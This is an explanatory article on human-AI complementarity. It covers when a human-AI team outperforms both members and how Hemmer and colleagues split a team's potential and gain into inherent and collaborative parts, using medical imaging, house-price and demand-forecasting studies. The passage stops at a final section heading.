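# Inherent and collaboration-produced complementarity in human-AI teams

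## How a human-AI team can beat both of its members

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system working on the same decision can do better together than either does alone. Researchers test for it by comparing how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI's help, on tasks such as reading medical scans, pricing houses and spotting fake reviews. When people with the AI's help do best, the gain can come from two sources. The person may have the right answer in some cases and the AI in others, so the team only has to pick the right one each time. Or the two may work out an answer that neither had at the start. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call gains from picking inherent and gains from new answers collaborative.

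### One X-ray, two readers

A 25-year-old man came to an emergency department in Mardin, Türkiye, short of breath, and had a chest X-ray. Within two minutes, a commercial AI program flagged a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with a confidence score of 91 out of 100. An emergency physician who later read the same image for research, without seeing the program's output, found no pneumothorax. A CT scan, which is far more sensitive than an X-ray, had already confirmed that there was one. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) describes this patient as one of 920 whose X-rays the program and the physician read separately.

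The man's X-ray, together with the question of whether it shows a pneumothorax, is one *case*. The program's "yes" and the physician's "no" are their *independent answers*, given before any contact between them. *Loss* is how far an answer is from the truth. When an answer can only be right or wrong, its loss is 0 if right and 1 if wrong, so the program's loss here is 0 and the physician's is 1. Damar and Yaman did not show the physician the program's answer, so this case has no *team answer*. If the physician had seen the program's flag before deciding, the physician's final decision would have been the team answer, with its own loss.

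Another patient, a 58-year-old man with a cough, had atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. This time the physician saw it and the program did not. Neither reader is better in every case, so they have to be compared across all cases. Damar and Yaman asked about eight possible findings in each of the 920 patients, for a total of 7,360 yes-or-no judgments. The program got 93.0% of them right and the physician 87.4%. The program has the lower average loss, so it is the *better member* of this pair.

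### Why the better member is the yardstick

Comparing how well people do with and without an AI assistant can miss much of what the AI could contribute. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written patient cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, and those who had only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher on the same cases than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage did not show up in the answers of the physicians who could consult it.

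Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed the same pattern across earlier experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations. In one of them people estimated house prices. Their average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, which looks like a success until one learns that the model's own average error was $200,000. In nearly all of the studies they reviewed, taking the person out would have improved the result. Bansal and colleagues argued that a team should instead aim for complementary performance, and the field took up their term *complementary team performance* for a team that does better than both of its members. In symbols, with L for the average loss over the same set of cases:

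L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

The inequality is strict, so a team that merely equals its better member does not qualify.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human-AI synergy" for a team that beats both of its members and "human augmentation" for one that beats the unaided human. Two results they cite from an earlier set of experiments show the difference. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was better than the people but worse than the AI. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which was better than either.

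The bird result is not typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that teams beat unaided humans by 0.64 standard deviations on average but fell 0.23 short of the better member. An updated analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), restricted to generative AI and covering an almost entirely different set of studies, found a similar gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better member. The evidence for the shortfall is much thinner than the evidence for the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI by itself. Experimenters who run that test may also differ from those who do not.

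Augmentation still matters where law or ethics requires a human to decide, because the AI alone is not an option and improving on the unaided human may be all that anyone wants. Beating the better member also doesn't guarantee good performance. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that a poor human and a poor AI can achieve complementary team performance just by being slightly less poor together. The criterion also doesn't measure how large the gain is or how much time and effort it took. Meeting it does establish that the team has done something that choosing one member for the whole job could not do.

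### Four groups of cases

When a task has right and wrong answers, sorting the cases by who gets them right working alone helps explain how a team can beat both of its members. In each case, both are right, only the human is, only the AI is, or neither is.

The table below does this for three sets of medical images: the chest X-rays, video clips of bowel lesions, and mammograms. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed the experiment with the video clips, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from 504 clips. They answered first by themselves, then saw an AI tool's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. The mammogram set, from *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, consists of 454 cancers that radiologists and an AI program either detected or missed. It contains no healthy patients,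 so it includes no false alarms.

| Share of cases | Chest X-rays (Damar and Yaman) | Bowel videos (Campagner and colleagues) | Breast cancers (*Enhancing Early Detection*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 82% | 63% | 45% |
| Only the human right | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| Only the AI right | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Neither right | 2% | 13% | 32% |
| Human alone | 87% | 77% | 54% |
| AI alone | 93% | 73% | 60% |
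| Better answer picked every time | 98% | 87% | 68% |

In all three columns, each party gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. The same is true of open-ended diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models of the GPT-4 generation on written patient cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30 to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When the physician missed it, the models included it 31 to 51% of the time.

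In *selection*, the team must give one of its two members' independent answers. Its choice affects whether it is right only when exactly one member is right. Suppose the AI is the better member. The team gains a case on the AI each time it picks the human's answer when only the human is right, and loses one each time it picks the human's answer when only the AI is right. The team beats the AI if the gains outnumber the losses.

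Campagner and colleagues turn this into a theorem for yes-or-no questions. If a team never abandons an answer that both members share, it beats both of them if and only if it is right more than half the time both when it sides with the human against the AI and when it sides with the AI against the human. The endoscopists sometimes abandoned a shared answer, so the theorem does not fit them exactly, but they met both conditions. They were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases where they kept their own diagnosis against the AI's, and in 827 of the 1,367 where they switched to the AI's. Their final diagnoses were correct 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI.

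The bottom row of the table shows the most that selection could achieve. *Perfect selection* is a hypothetical rule that picks the better independent answer in every case. Teams can't apply it because they would need to know the truth beforehand, but researchers can compute its result afterwards as a baseline. The endoscopists' 80% was well below the 87% that perfect selection would have given them.

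Real rules can do much worse than that. Damar and Yaman computed what would happen if the hospital accepted every finding that either reader reported. The share of true findings caught would rise from 73% for the program alone to 90%, but the hospital would also accept both readers' false alarms. Over all 7,360 judgments, the rule is right about 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the program alone. A hospital might still want the rule, because missing a pneumothorax does more harm than an unnecessary second look, and a loss that weighted the two errors accordingly could reverse the ranking. But a team can know that its two readers err in different places and still have no way to tell which one to believe.

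Selecting one member's answer cannot help when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong members have given the same answer, so their answers show no sign of a problem, and the team would have to reject an answer they agree on. With three or more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who diagnoses a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer, when the patient has a benign tumour. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan led to the AI's answer, or the AI receives the patient's history, they may together reach the correct diagnosis, which neither had proposed. For numerical estimates, the members don't even need to exchange information, because the average of two wrong numbers can be closer to the truth than either number.

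Some of these cases may be impossible for any team to get right from the original material alone. Doctors used other means, such as ultrasound, MRI or a physical examination, to find the 145 breast cancers that both radiologists and AI had missed on the mammogram. Damar and Yaman also warn that an abnormality visible on CT may not show up on an ordinary X-ray. The size of the "neither" group is therefore an upper limit on what new answers could add, and the true limit may be lower.

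### Why two parties give different answers

Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences to two sources: the information each decision-maker receives and how each processes it. They call a difference in information *information asymmetry*, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient but a program has only the pixels. They call a difference in processing *capability asymmetry*. The chest X-ray study is a fairly pure instance of capability asymmetry, because the physician saw only the image, without symptoms or earlier scans. The program's advantage at spotting pneumothorax and the physician's occasional success with atelectasis must therefore come from how each read the same image.

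Ferrario and colleagues object that this picture is so general that it fits almost any pair of decision-makers, and that it doesn't explain how the pair combines two answers into one. The criticism is fair because the picture explains why disagreements exist, but a team also needs a way to resolve them.

### Picking answers or producing them

When a team beats its better member, the score alone often doesn't show whether the team chose well between its members' answers or produced correct answers that neither had given. Hemmer and colleagues use an invented example of 25 cases in which the AI is wrong in 13, the human in 15, and both in 5. A team that makes nine errors makes four fewer than the AI. It could have adopted four correct answers from the human, or solved four of the five cases that both members got wrong. Perfect selection between the members' answers would still leave five errors,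 so only a team with fewer than five must have produced at least one correct answer that neither member gave.

Psychologists had long before met the same problem in groups of people. Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of group tasks includes tasks in which a group must choose one of its members' proposals. The group's potential in such a task is the best proposal that any member makes alone, which for a single problem amounts to perfect selection (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012, *Group Performance and Leadership*). Performance below this potential is called a process loss, and performance above it a process gain. Losses are easy to find, as in a 1954 experiment with three-man American bomber crews. The crews failed to adopt the solution one time in ten when the pilot had solved the problem beforehand, and one time in three when the solver was the gunner, who ranked lowest.

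Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, cite Steiner when they ask whether people who improve with a language model have achieved something jointly or only adopted answers the model already had. They define synergy broadly, including explanations and joint reasoning that lead to a new answer as well as good judgment about whose answer to adopt. A team could therefore show synergy without producing an answer that neither member already had, so a report of synergy does not by itself show where the gain came from.

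## Dividing the potential and the gain into two parts

To find out where a team's gain comes from, Hemmer and colleagues compare the losses of the human's independent answer, the AI's independent answer, and the team answer in every case. They calculate how much a team could gain over its better member, called the *complementarity potential*, from the two independent answers alone. They then use the team answer to calculate how much it did gain, called the *complementarity effect*. They divide both amounts into an inherent part and a collaborative part.

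### What a team could gain

As before, L is the average loss over all cases. The loss in a single case is ℓ. A team that got everything right would have a loss of 0, so the most it could gain is the whole loss of its better member:

total potential = min{L(human), L(AI)}

Suppose that the AI is the better member. (If the human is, the two change places in everything that follows.) The AI has the lower loss on average, but in some cases the human's answer is closer to the truth. The *inherent potential* is the loss the AI could avoid by taking over the human's answer in those cases:

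inherent potential = average of max{0, ℓ(AI) − ℓ(human)}

A case counts as 0 here if the AI's answer was already at least as good as the human's. Some loss usually remains even when the better of the two answers stands in every case, and this is the *collaborative potential*:

collaborative potential = average of min{ℓ(human), ℓ(AI)}

It is the same number as the average loss under perfect selection.

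The inherent and collaborative parts add up to the AI's average loss because they add up to its loss in each case. Suppose a house is worth $500,000, and the AI values it at $540,000 and the human at $520,000. Replacing the AI's estimate with the human's would cut the AI's $40,000 loss by $20,000, which is the inherent part. The remaining $20,000 is the collaborative part. If the two estimates were swapped, the AI's loss would be $20,000, all of it collaborative because the human's estimate would be worse.

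When answers are simply right or wrong, the inherent potential is the share of cases that only the weaker member got right, and the collaborative potential is the share that both got wrong. The split varies widely across the three sets of medical images in the previous section. The inherent potential was 5 of the program's 7 percentage points of error on the chest X-rays, 10 of the endoscopists' 23 on the bowel videos, and 8 of the program's 40 on the breast cancers. Someone who always knew which member to believe could remove most of the errors on the X-rays but only a fifth of those on the mammograms.

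### What a team does gain

The total effect is the better member's average loss minus the team's:

total effect = min{L(human), L(AI)} − L(team)

The gain is positive exactly when the team achieves complementary team performance. Dividing it is more complicated than dividing the potential, because a team answer can be better than both independent answers, worse than both, or somewhere in between. Hemmer and colleagues keep the better member as the reference and use the order of the three losses to divide the gain. The table gives their rules for cases where the AI is better on average, with examples in thousands of dollars.

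| Order of losses in the case | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ(AI) > ℓ(team) ≥ ℓ(human) | ℓ(AI) − ℓ(team) | 0 | AI off by 40, human by 20, team by 30: inherent 10, collaborative 0 |
| ℓ(AI) > ℓ(human) > ℓ(team) | ℓ(AI) − ℓ(human) | ℓ(human) − ℓ(team) | AI off by 40, human by 20, team by 5: inherent 20, collaborative 15 |
| ℓ(human) ≥ ℓ(AI) > ℓ(team) | 0 | ℓ(AI) − ℓ(team) | AI off by 20, human by 40, team by 5: inherent 0, collaborative 15 |
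| ℓ(team) > ℓ(AI) | 0 | ℓ(AI) − ℓ(team), which is negative | AI off by 20, human by 40, team by 30: inherent 0, collaborative −10 |

If the team's loss equals the AI's, both effects are 0. The two effects in every row sum to ℓ(AI) − ℓ(team), so over all cases they sum to the total effect.

An improvement on the AI's answer is inherent as long as the human's own answer was at least that good. Anything better than both answers is collaborative. So is any damage, meaning a team answer worse than the one the AI would have given by itself. Two lines can replace the table:

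inherent effect = average of max{0, ℓ(AI) − max[ℓ(human), ℓ(team)]}

collaborative effect = average of max{0, min[ℓ(human), ℓ(AI)] − ℓ(team)} − average of max{0, ℓ(team) − ℓ(AI)}

The minus sign in the second line causes most of the difficulties with the framework.

### The 25 cases again

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the division with the invented example from the previous section, where they count errors instead of averaging them. The AI's 13 errors are the total potential. The human is right in 8 of those cases, so the inherent potential is 8 and the collaborative potential is the remaining 5.

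The team's nine errors are a gain of 4 over the AI. The figures that Hemmer and colleagues give for this team are enough to reconstruct what happened in each group of cases:

| Group | Cases | Team right | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human right | 8 | 3 | +3 | 0 |
| Neither right | 5 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| AI right, with or without the human | 12 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
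| All | 25 | 16 | +3 | +1 |

So the gain of 4 consists of an inherent effect of 3 and a collaborative effect of 1. The collaborative effect is a net figure, because the team found three correct answers that neither member had but gave up two that the AI had supplied.

### The collaborative effect is a net figure

Because the collaborative effect subtracts damage from new gains, it can be zero or negative even in a team that solved problems neither member could solve alone. Two teams can also have identical effects when only one of them solved any such problems. For example, one team working on the same 25 cases might adopt six of the human's eight useful answers, abandon two correct answers from the AI, and solve none of the five cases that both members got wrong on their own. It would make nine errors, with an inherent effect of 6 and a collaborative effect of −2. A second team might also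 adopt six of the eight, but abandon five correct AI answers and solve three of the five hard cases. It would also make nine errors and have the same two effects.

This also happens in real data. In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, the collaborative effect was negative overall, although for three of the 15 houses the team estimates were on average more accurate than both the human's and the AI's. In a preprint of the same paper, they remark that an experiment of this kind "naturally fosters" a negative collaborative effect. People who see an AI's estimate after making their own tend to settle somewhere between the two. If both estimates were too high and the AI's was closer, any move from it toward their own makes the result worse, and the collaborative effect includes all of that loss.

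A positive collaborative effect is more informative. Damage can only lower the effect, so when answers are either right or wrong, the team must have produced at least that many new correct answers. It can't have produced more than the collaborative potential. In the example, the effect is +1 and the potential is 5, so the number of new correct answers must be between one and five, and it is actually three.

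### Bad choices count as collaboration

Suppose the AI is right, the human is wrong, and the team goes with the human. This is a failure of selection, because the team only chose between two answers and worked out nothing jointly. Under the formulas, however, the error lowers the collaborative effect and leaves the inherent effect, which can never fall below zero, unchanged.

Hemmer and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in the preprint, warning readers not to interpret a negative collaborative effect as unrealised inherent potential because the damage can occur whatever the human's own answer was. They are right, since a team can also abandon an answer that both members had right. But the formula counts this unusual case and an ordinary wrong choice in the same number.

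A team that only selects between the human's and the AI's independent answers can never do better than both, so its collaborative effect is zero or negative. Gains from correctly choosing the human's answer over the AI's count toward the inherent effect, while losses from wrongly choosing it count toward the collaborative effect. Choosing the human more often therefore tends to raise the inherent effect and lower the collaborative effect, even if the team's ability to tell who is right doesn't change.

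A person who ignores the AI altogether gets the highest possible inherent effect in the 25 cases, 8 out of 8, because they keep all eight answers that only the human had right. They also lose the ten cases that only the AI had right, so the collaborative effect is −10. The total is −2, which is correct because the human alone makes two more errors than the AI.

This matters for a ratio that Hemmer and colleagues report in both of their experiments, the inherent effect divided by the inherent potential. They treat a higher ratio as a sign that people made better use of what the two team members knew. But the ratio can also rise because people trusted themselves more, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The total gain rose along with the ratio in both experiments, so their conclusion holds there, but the ratio alone would not have shown this.

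The opposite mistake, following the AI when it is wrong, makes both effects 0 because the team's loss then equals the AI's. If the human had been right, the mistake shows up only as unused inherent potential. In discussing their image experiment, Hemmer and colleagues attribute a fall in the collaborative effect to people either relying on wrong AI answers or failing to rely on right ones. Under their formula, only the second explanation is possible when the AI is the reference.

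### The collaborative potential is a remainder

Collaborative potential is defined without reference to collaboration, as the loss that remains after perfect selection. Some of that loss may be impossible to remove. Two identical houses can go on sale at different prices, so even a person with all the information that the human and the AI hold between them would misjudge at least one. Hemmer and colleagues write that a team can solve the five hardest cases only through collaboration, "if at all", but their formula has no such qualification because it measures the distance to a loss of zero.

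The formulas can give a large potential even when no gain can be expected. If a person and a program independently guess the results of 100 fair coin tosses, each will be wrong about 50 times, and both will be wrong on about 25 of the same tosses. The formulas then give a total potential of about 50 errors, half of it inherent and half collaborative. But neither discussion between the two nor any rule for choosing between their guesses would be expected to reduce the number of errors.

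More surprisingly, the inherent potential in this task is also an illusion. The weaker member's correct answers count towards it even when they are lucky guesses, and perfect selection keeps every lucky guess because it chooses with the correct answers already known. When luck plays a large part in a task, a team may therefore be unable to match perfect selection even if its members share everything they know.

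*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* supports the same conclusion mathematically for yes-or-no questions. It considers parties who state calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance turn out to be a yes. It proves that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or a no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party. A large inherent potential therefore doesn't guarantee that a team can realize any of it with a formula chosen in advance.

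The theorem covers only rules that use nothing but the stated probabilities. Campagner and colleagues also let the final decision depend on the details of the case, which they consider necessary for their analysis given such results. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a program can look at the scan again, while a rule based only on their two percentages does not use the scan.

Hemmer and colleagues write in the published paper that teams can realise the collaborative potential only if the members interact and learn from each other. But they note in the preprint that, for numerical estimates, simply averaging the two answers may also do better than either one alone. The formula contains only losses, so it does not distinguish averaging from interaction, and a positive collaborative effect in a numerical task is not by itself evidence that the members learned from each other.

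### When the better member changes

The total potential equals the better member's loss, so it shrinks whenever the better member improves. Suppose an AI makes 13 errors in 25 cases and the team makes nine, a gain of 4 over the AI. A new version of the AI makes eight errors in the same cases, which lowers the total potential from 13 to 8. If the team now makes seven errors, its gain is only 1. The new team performs better than the old one, but its complementarity effect is a quarter of the size. Comparing effects across different AI systems can therefore mislead unless the teams' losses are also reported.

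An improvement in the weaker member, by contrast, leaves the total potential unchanged as long as that member remains the weaker one. Any increase in the inherent part then reduces the collaborative part by the same amount. Both experiments by Hemmer and colleagues compare two conditions in which the AI has the same average loss, so the total potential is constant and the two parts must move in opposite directions. A fall in the collaborative potential there follows arithmetically from one of the two independent answers being closer to the truth more often. It does not mean that the human and the AI had less useful information to exchange.

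When the human and the AI are about equally good, the split between the inherent and collaborative effects becomes unstable. Suppose each makes ten errors, two of them shared. The team is right in seven of the eight cases that only the human got right, five of the eight that only the AI got right, and all the cases that both got right, but it fails on the two shared errors. It makes six errors, a gain of 4. With the AI as the reference, the inherent effect is 7 and the collaborative effect is −3. With the human as the reference, they are 5 and −1. The formulas use the AI as the reference in a tie, but one more error by the AI would make the human the reference and change both effects substantially, even if the team behaved the same way.

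### Measuring against perfect selection instead

The total effect asks whether a team beats the better of its two members. One can also ask whether it beats the better of their two answers in every case. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sets the two comparisons side by side and prefers the stricter one for medical diagnosis, court decisions and other work in which individual errors matter. The stricter measure replaces the better member's loss with the loss under perfect selection. In the terms of Hemmer and colleagues, this is

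gain over perfect selection = collaborative potential − L(team) = total effect − inherent potential

A team therefore exceeds perfect selection only if its total gain is larger than the inherent potential. The team in the 25 cases gained 4, but choosing perfectly between its members' answers would have gained 8. It fell short even though its collaborative effect was positive and it found three answers that neither member had.

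Ferrario proves, for any number of members and any loss, that selecting among the members' answers can never produce a positive value on the stricter measure. A positive value therefore requires answers that no member gave, but such answers do not guarantee one, as the 25 cases show.

One of Ferrario's examples shows how much the two comparisons can differ. The team's loss of 1 is lower than the better member's average loss of 2, so the team succeeds by that comparison. In every case, however, one member had a better answer than the team, and perfect selection would have had a loss of 0. The two comparisons agree only when one member is at least as good as the other in every case, meaning there is no inherent potential.

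The stricter test is right for deciding whether a team produced something beyond its members' answers, but less suitable for deciding whether to use the team at all. A hospital cannot always select the better of the program's and the physicians' answers, so its real alternative to the team may be the program alone or the physicians alone. Ferrario accepts the ordinary comparison for large-scale or low-stakes work, but warns that it can make teams look more complementary than they are.

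A gain also looks larger or smaller depending on the baseline it is measured against. Hemmer and colleagues express the gain of 4 as 31% of the total potential of 13. The same gain is 50% of the 8 that perfect selection would have saved. Riedl and Weidmann use a measure of the second kind when they reanalyse experiments in which people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not discuss them. Those teams realised between 21 and 38% of the gain that perfect selection would have offered. This denominator is fairer for a team that can only select one member's answer, because such a team cannot achieve the rest of the total potential.

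### What the split is good for

Hemmer and colleagues wanted to know more than whether a team beat its better member, and they point out that earlier formal work had not separated what a team could gain from what it does gain. Additivity was central to their design. All the quantities are in the same unit, such as dollars or a share of errors, and the parts always sum to the difference that an ordinary comparison would report.

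The framework also accepts many kinds of loss, so the same formulas cover diagnoses and price estimates. Hemmer and colleagues list precision as a possible measure of performance, but the formulas do not apply to it directly, because precision is the share of positive findings that are true, not an average of losses over a fixed set of cases. The choice of loss can also change the split. If the AI is off by $40,000 on a house and the human by $20,000, the inherent part is half of the AI's loss under absolute error and three quarters under squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

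Before a team exists, researchers can use the potential to see where improvement might come from, because they can collect the two sets of independent answers separately, as Damar and Yaman did with the chest X-rays. Training people to judge when to trust the AI cannot achieve much if the inherent potential is small. If it is large, such training is worth trying, although some of that potential may be due to luck.

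Calculating the effects also requires the human to answer before seeing the AI's answer, because otherwise there is no independent answer for comparison. Hemmer and colleagues note that other procedures might give different results, since people who see the AI's answer first may think less about the case themselves. They add in the preprint that having to answer first may itself influence behaviour. The effects therefore describe a team working under this procedure.

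These calculations also require the true answers. Ferrario and colleagues stress that such measures summarise past cases, so a physician cannot use them to decide whom to believe about a current patient. If the physician already knew the truth, the AI's prediction would be redundant. They add that researchers know little about how stable the results are once developers update the AI or its users gain experience, and that the team can do worse for a group of patients even when its average is good.

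For studies with right and wrong answers, researchers can remove most of the ambiguity by publishing separate counts of new correct answers and lost correct answers. The reliance patterns of Campagner and colleagues make this possible because they record whether the human, the AI and the team were right in each case. When only the two net effects are available, the safest comparisons are between teams that face the same cases with an equally accurate AI. The total potential is then the same for both teams, so a difference in the total effect is a difference in how well they did. The house-price experiment meets this condition because everyone gets the same AI and only what the human can see changes.

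## Different information as a source of gains

Information asymmetry often arises because some of what people know is never digitised. Hemmer and colleagues point out that digitising it may be impossible or too expensive. The AI can also have information that the person lacks. For example, a driver-assistance system may use readings from lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, that the driver cannot see.

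Differences in information can add to either the inherent or the collaborative part of the complementarity potential. Suppose a program values a house from its size, its address and local prices, and a buyer who has walked through it knows that the roof leaks. If knowing about the roof makes the buyer's estimate the closer one, the improvement is inherent, because the team only has to adopt the buyer's number. Suppose instead that the buyer knows little about local prices, so both estimates are far off. A good estimate then requires subtracting the cost of a new roof from the program's price. Hemmer and colleagues count that gain as collaborative, because combining the two facts gives an answer that neither party had.

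Psychologists have long studied groups with "hidden profile" problems, in which each member receives only some of the facts and no one can solve the problem without combining them. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a person leads a team of AI agents through such problems. The leader has to collect the facts, divide the time so that the team covers every relevant option, and make the final decision.

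### Matching bits

The smallest problem of this kind uses two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows one bit, the AI knows the other, and the task is to say whether the two bits match. Each party alone is right half the time, because the unknown bit is as likely to match the known one as not. If they share their bits, they are always right.

Suppose that, without the other's bit, each party guesses at random. Both guesses are right in a quarter of the cases, only the human's in another quarter, only the AI's in another, and neither in the remaining quarter. The formulas from the previous section give inherent and collaborative potentials of 0.25 each. A team that exchanges its bits makes no errors, so it realises both potentials in full, with inherent and collaborative effects of 0.25 each.

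Half of the gain therefore looks as if the team had adopted correct answers from the human. But nobody could have identified those answers beforehand, because a correct guess looks the same as a wrong one until someone compares the bits, and by then the guesses are no longer needed. Without the bits, any rule for choosing between the two guesses is right half the time, no better than either party alone, so the whole gain comes from exchanging the bits.

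The split even changes with the way the two parties happen to guess:

| How they guess | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect | Perfect selection is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% of the time |
| Both always answer "match" | 0 | 0.5 | 50% of the time |
| Human always answers "match", AI always "no match" | 0.5 | 0 | 100% of the time |

All three rows have the same bits, exchange and team answers. In the bottom row, one of the two guesses is right in every case, so the entire gain counts as inherent under the formulas, and the team only equals perfect selection. A team can therefore get every answer by exchanging information and still not exceed perfect selection.

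The random guesses give the same potentials as the coin tosses in the previous section, even though talking removes every error here and would be worthless there. The independent answers alone therefore do not show whether the two parties hold facts that would settle the case.

Real facts are rarely worthless on their own, but they can be nearly so and still be useful together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI use separate evidence, and each flags 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who do not. Considered alone, a flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, because most of the people flagged are healthy. If both flag the same person, the chance is 83.1%.

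Suppose that treatment requires a chance of disease above 50%. Neither the doctor nor the AI would recommend it alone, so in a population of a million they would both miss all 1,000 people with the disease. Treating everyone with two flags would reach 490 of them, along with about 100 healthy people. The formulas count this entire net gain of 390 correct decisions as collaborative, because the doctor and the AI always gave the same answer, "no", when working independently. They don't need to discuss anything, but someone has to see both flags and know that they rest on separate evidence. If both came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag would leave the chance at 6.5%.

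### The house-price experiment

Hemmer and colleagues created an information asymmetry by giving people photographs of the houses but withholding them from an AI. They used most of a set of 15,474 houses, with listing prices between $195,000 and $2 million, to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The experiment used 15 detached houses that the model had not trained on.

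The analysis covers 101 people recruited online. Of these, 53 were randomly assigned to see the same facts as the AI, and 48 to see those facts and a photograph of each house. Participants first estimated the price alone. They then saw the AI's estimate, with an uncertainty range, and adjusted it to produce the team answer. The table gives the average results in dollars.

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
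|---|---|---|
| Error, human alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| Error, AI alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Error, team | 160,095 | 148,009 |
| Inherent potential | 42,995 | 61,970 |
| Collaborative potential | 120,085 | 101,110 |
| Inherent effect | 14,468 | 27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −11,483 | −12,789 |
| Total effect | 2,985 | 15,071 |

Teams with photographs beat the AI by $15,071, while teams without them beat it by $2,985, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants were randomly assigned to see the photographs or not, and all had the same AI, so this is good evidence that giving one party an extra source of information can produce complementary team performance.

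The photographs reduced the average error by $50,772 for people working alone and by $12,086 for the teams. The teams may have gained less because the AI's data already included some of what a photograph shows, such as the size of the house. People may also have learned things from the photographs that they did not use in the final estimate. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

Only $18,975 of the $61,970 in inherent potential measured with photographs can be credited to the photographs. The inherent potential was $42,995 even for people who had no facts about the house that the AI lacked, so about two thirds of the total would probably have existed without the photographs. General knowledge about American cities, different ways of weighing the same facts, or luck could each account for some of that.

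People also realised more of the inherent potential when they had photographs, 45% compared with 34% without them. Hemmer and colleagues had thought the opposite possible, since people who know they have more information than the AI might ignore it. The entire improvement in the teams' gain appears in the inherent effect, and the collaborative effect did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

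A person can combine the AI's information with a photograph without the formulas recording a collaborative effect. The numbers are therefore not enough to conclude that the photographs helped people choose between their own estimate and the AI's, and that hardly anyone combined the two sources. Suppose a run-down house is listed at $500,000. The AI values it at $600,000, and a person who has seen the photograph says $460,000. On seeing the AI's estimate, the person takes it as a guide to local prices, deducts $50,000 for the state of the building, and settles on $550,000. The person has used both sources, but the team's error of $50,000 lies between the AI's $100,000 and the person's $40,000, so the formulas record an inherent effect of $50,000 and no collaborative effect.

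On three houses, the teams did better on average than either the human or the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues regard this as proof that the collaborative part of complementarity exists, although simply averaging the human and AI estimates could produce the same result. The participants were not professional valuers, and the "true" price was only the seller's asking price. The difference in information was also artificial. Many current AI models can interpret photographs, so a lasting human advantage would have to come from facts that nobody has recorded.

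### Getting a private fact into the team answer

People who know something an algorithm doesn't may still use that knowledge badly. In an experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted the demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's forecast the same weight for every product, whether or not they had valuable private information about it. This habit increased the prediction error by 20 to 61%.

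For example, suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The first forecast is correct, but a manager knows of a special order for 50 more units of the second product, so its actual sales will be 150. The manager's own forecasts are each 10 units too high, at 110 and 160. Averaging them with the algorithm's gives 105 and 130. This raises the first forecast by 5 units for no good reason, and the second by only 30 when the special order justified 50. Adding the special order to the algorithm's second forecast and leaving the first unchanged would have given the correct figures of 100 and 150.

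*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how far to adjust the algorithm's sales forecast to account for what only they know, rather than asking for their own forecast. The paper shows mathematically that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgment contains random error. An adjustment includes only people's errors about their private information, while a full forecast also includes their errors about everything else that affects sales.

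The demand experiments support the idea. Showing people which inputs the algorithm used, even when they could not see how it worked, reduced prediction error by 25%, presumably because they could then tell which of their facts the algorithm lacked. Steering people away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm only because of private information, reduced error by 34%. Hemmer and colleagues also asked their participants to adjust the AI's estimate, but first had them commit to a full estimate of their own, which may have encouraged averaging.

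### Measuring unused information

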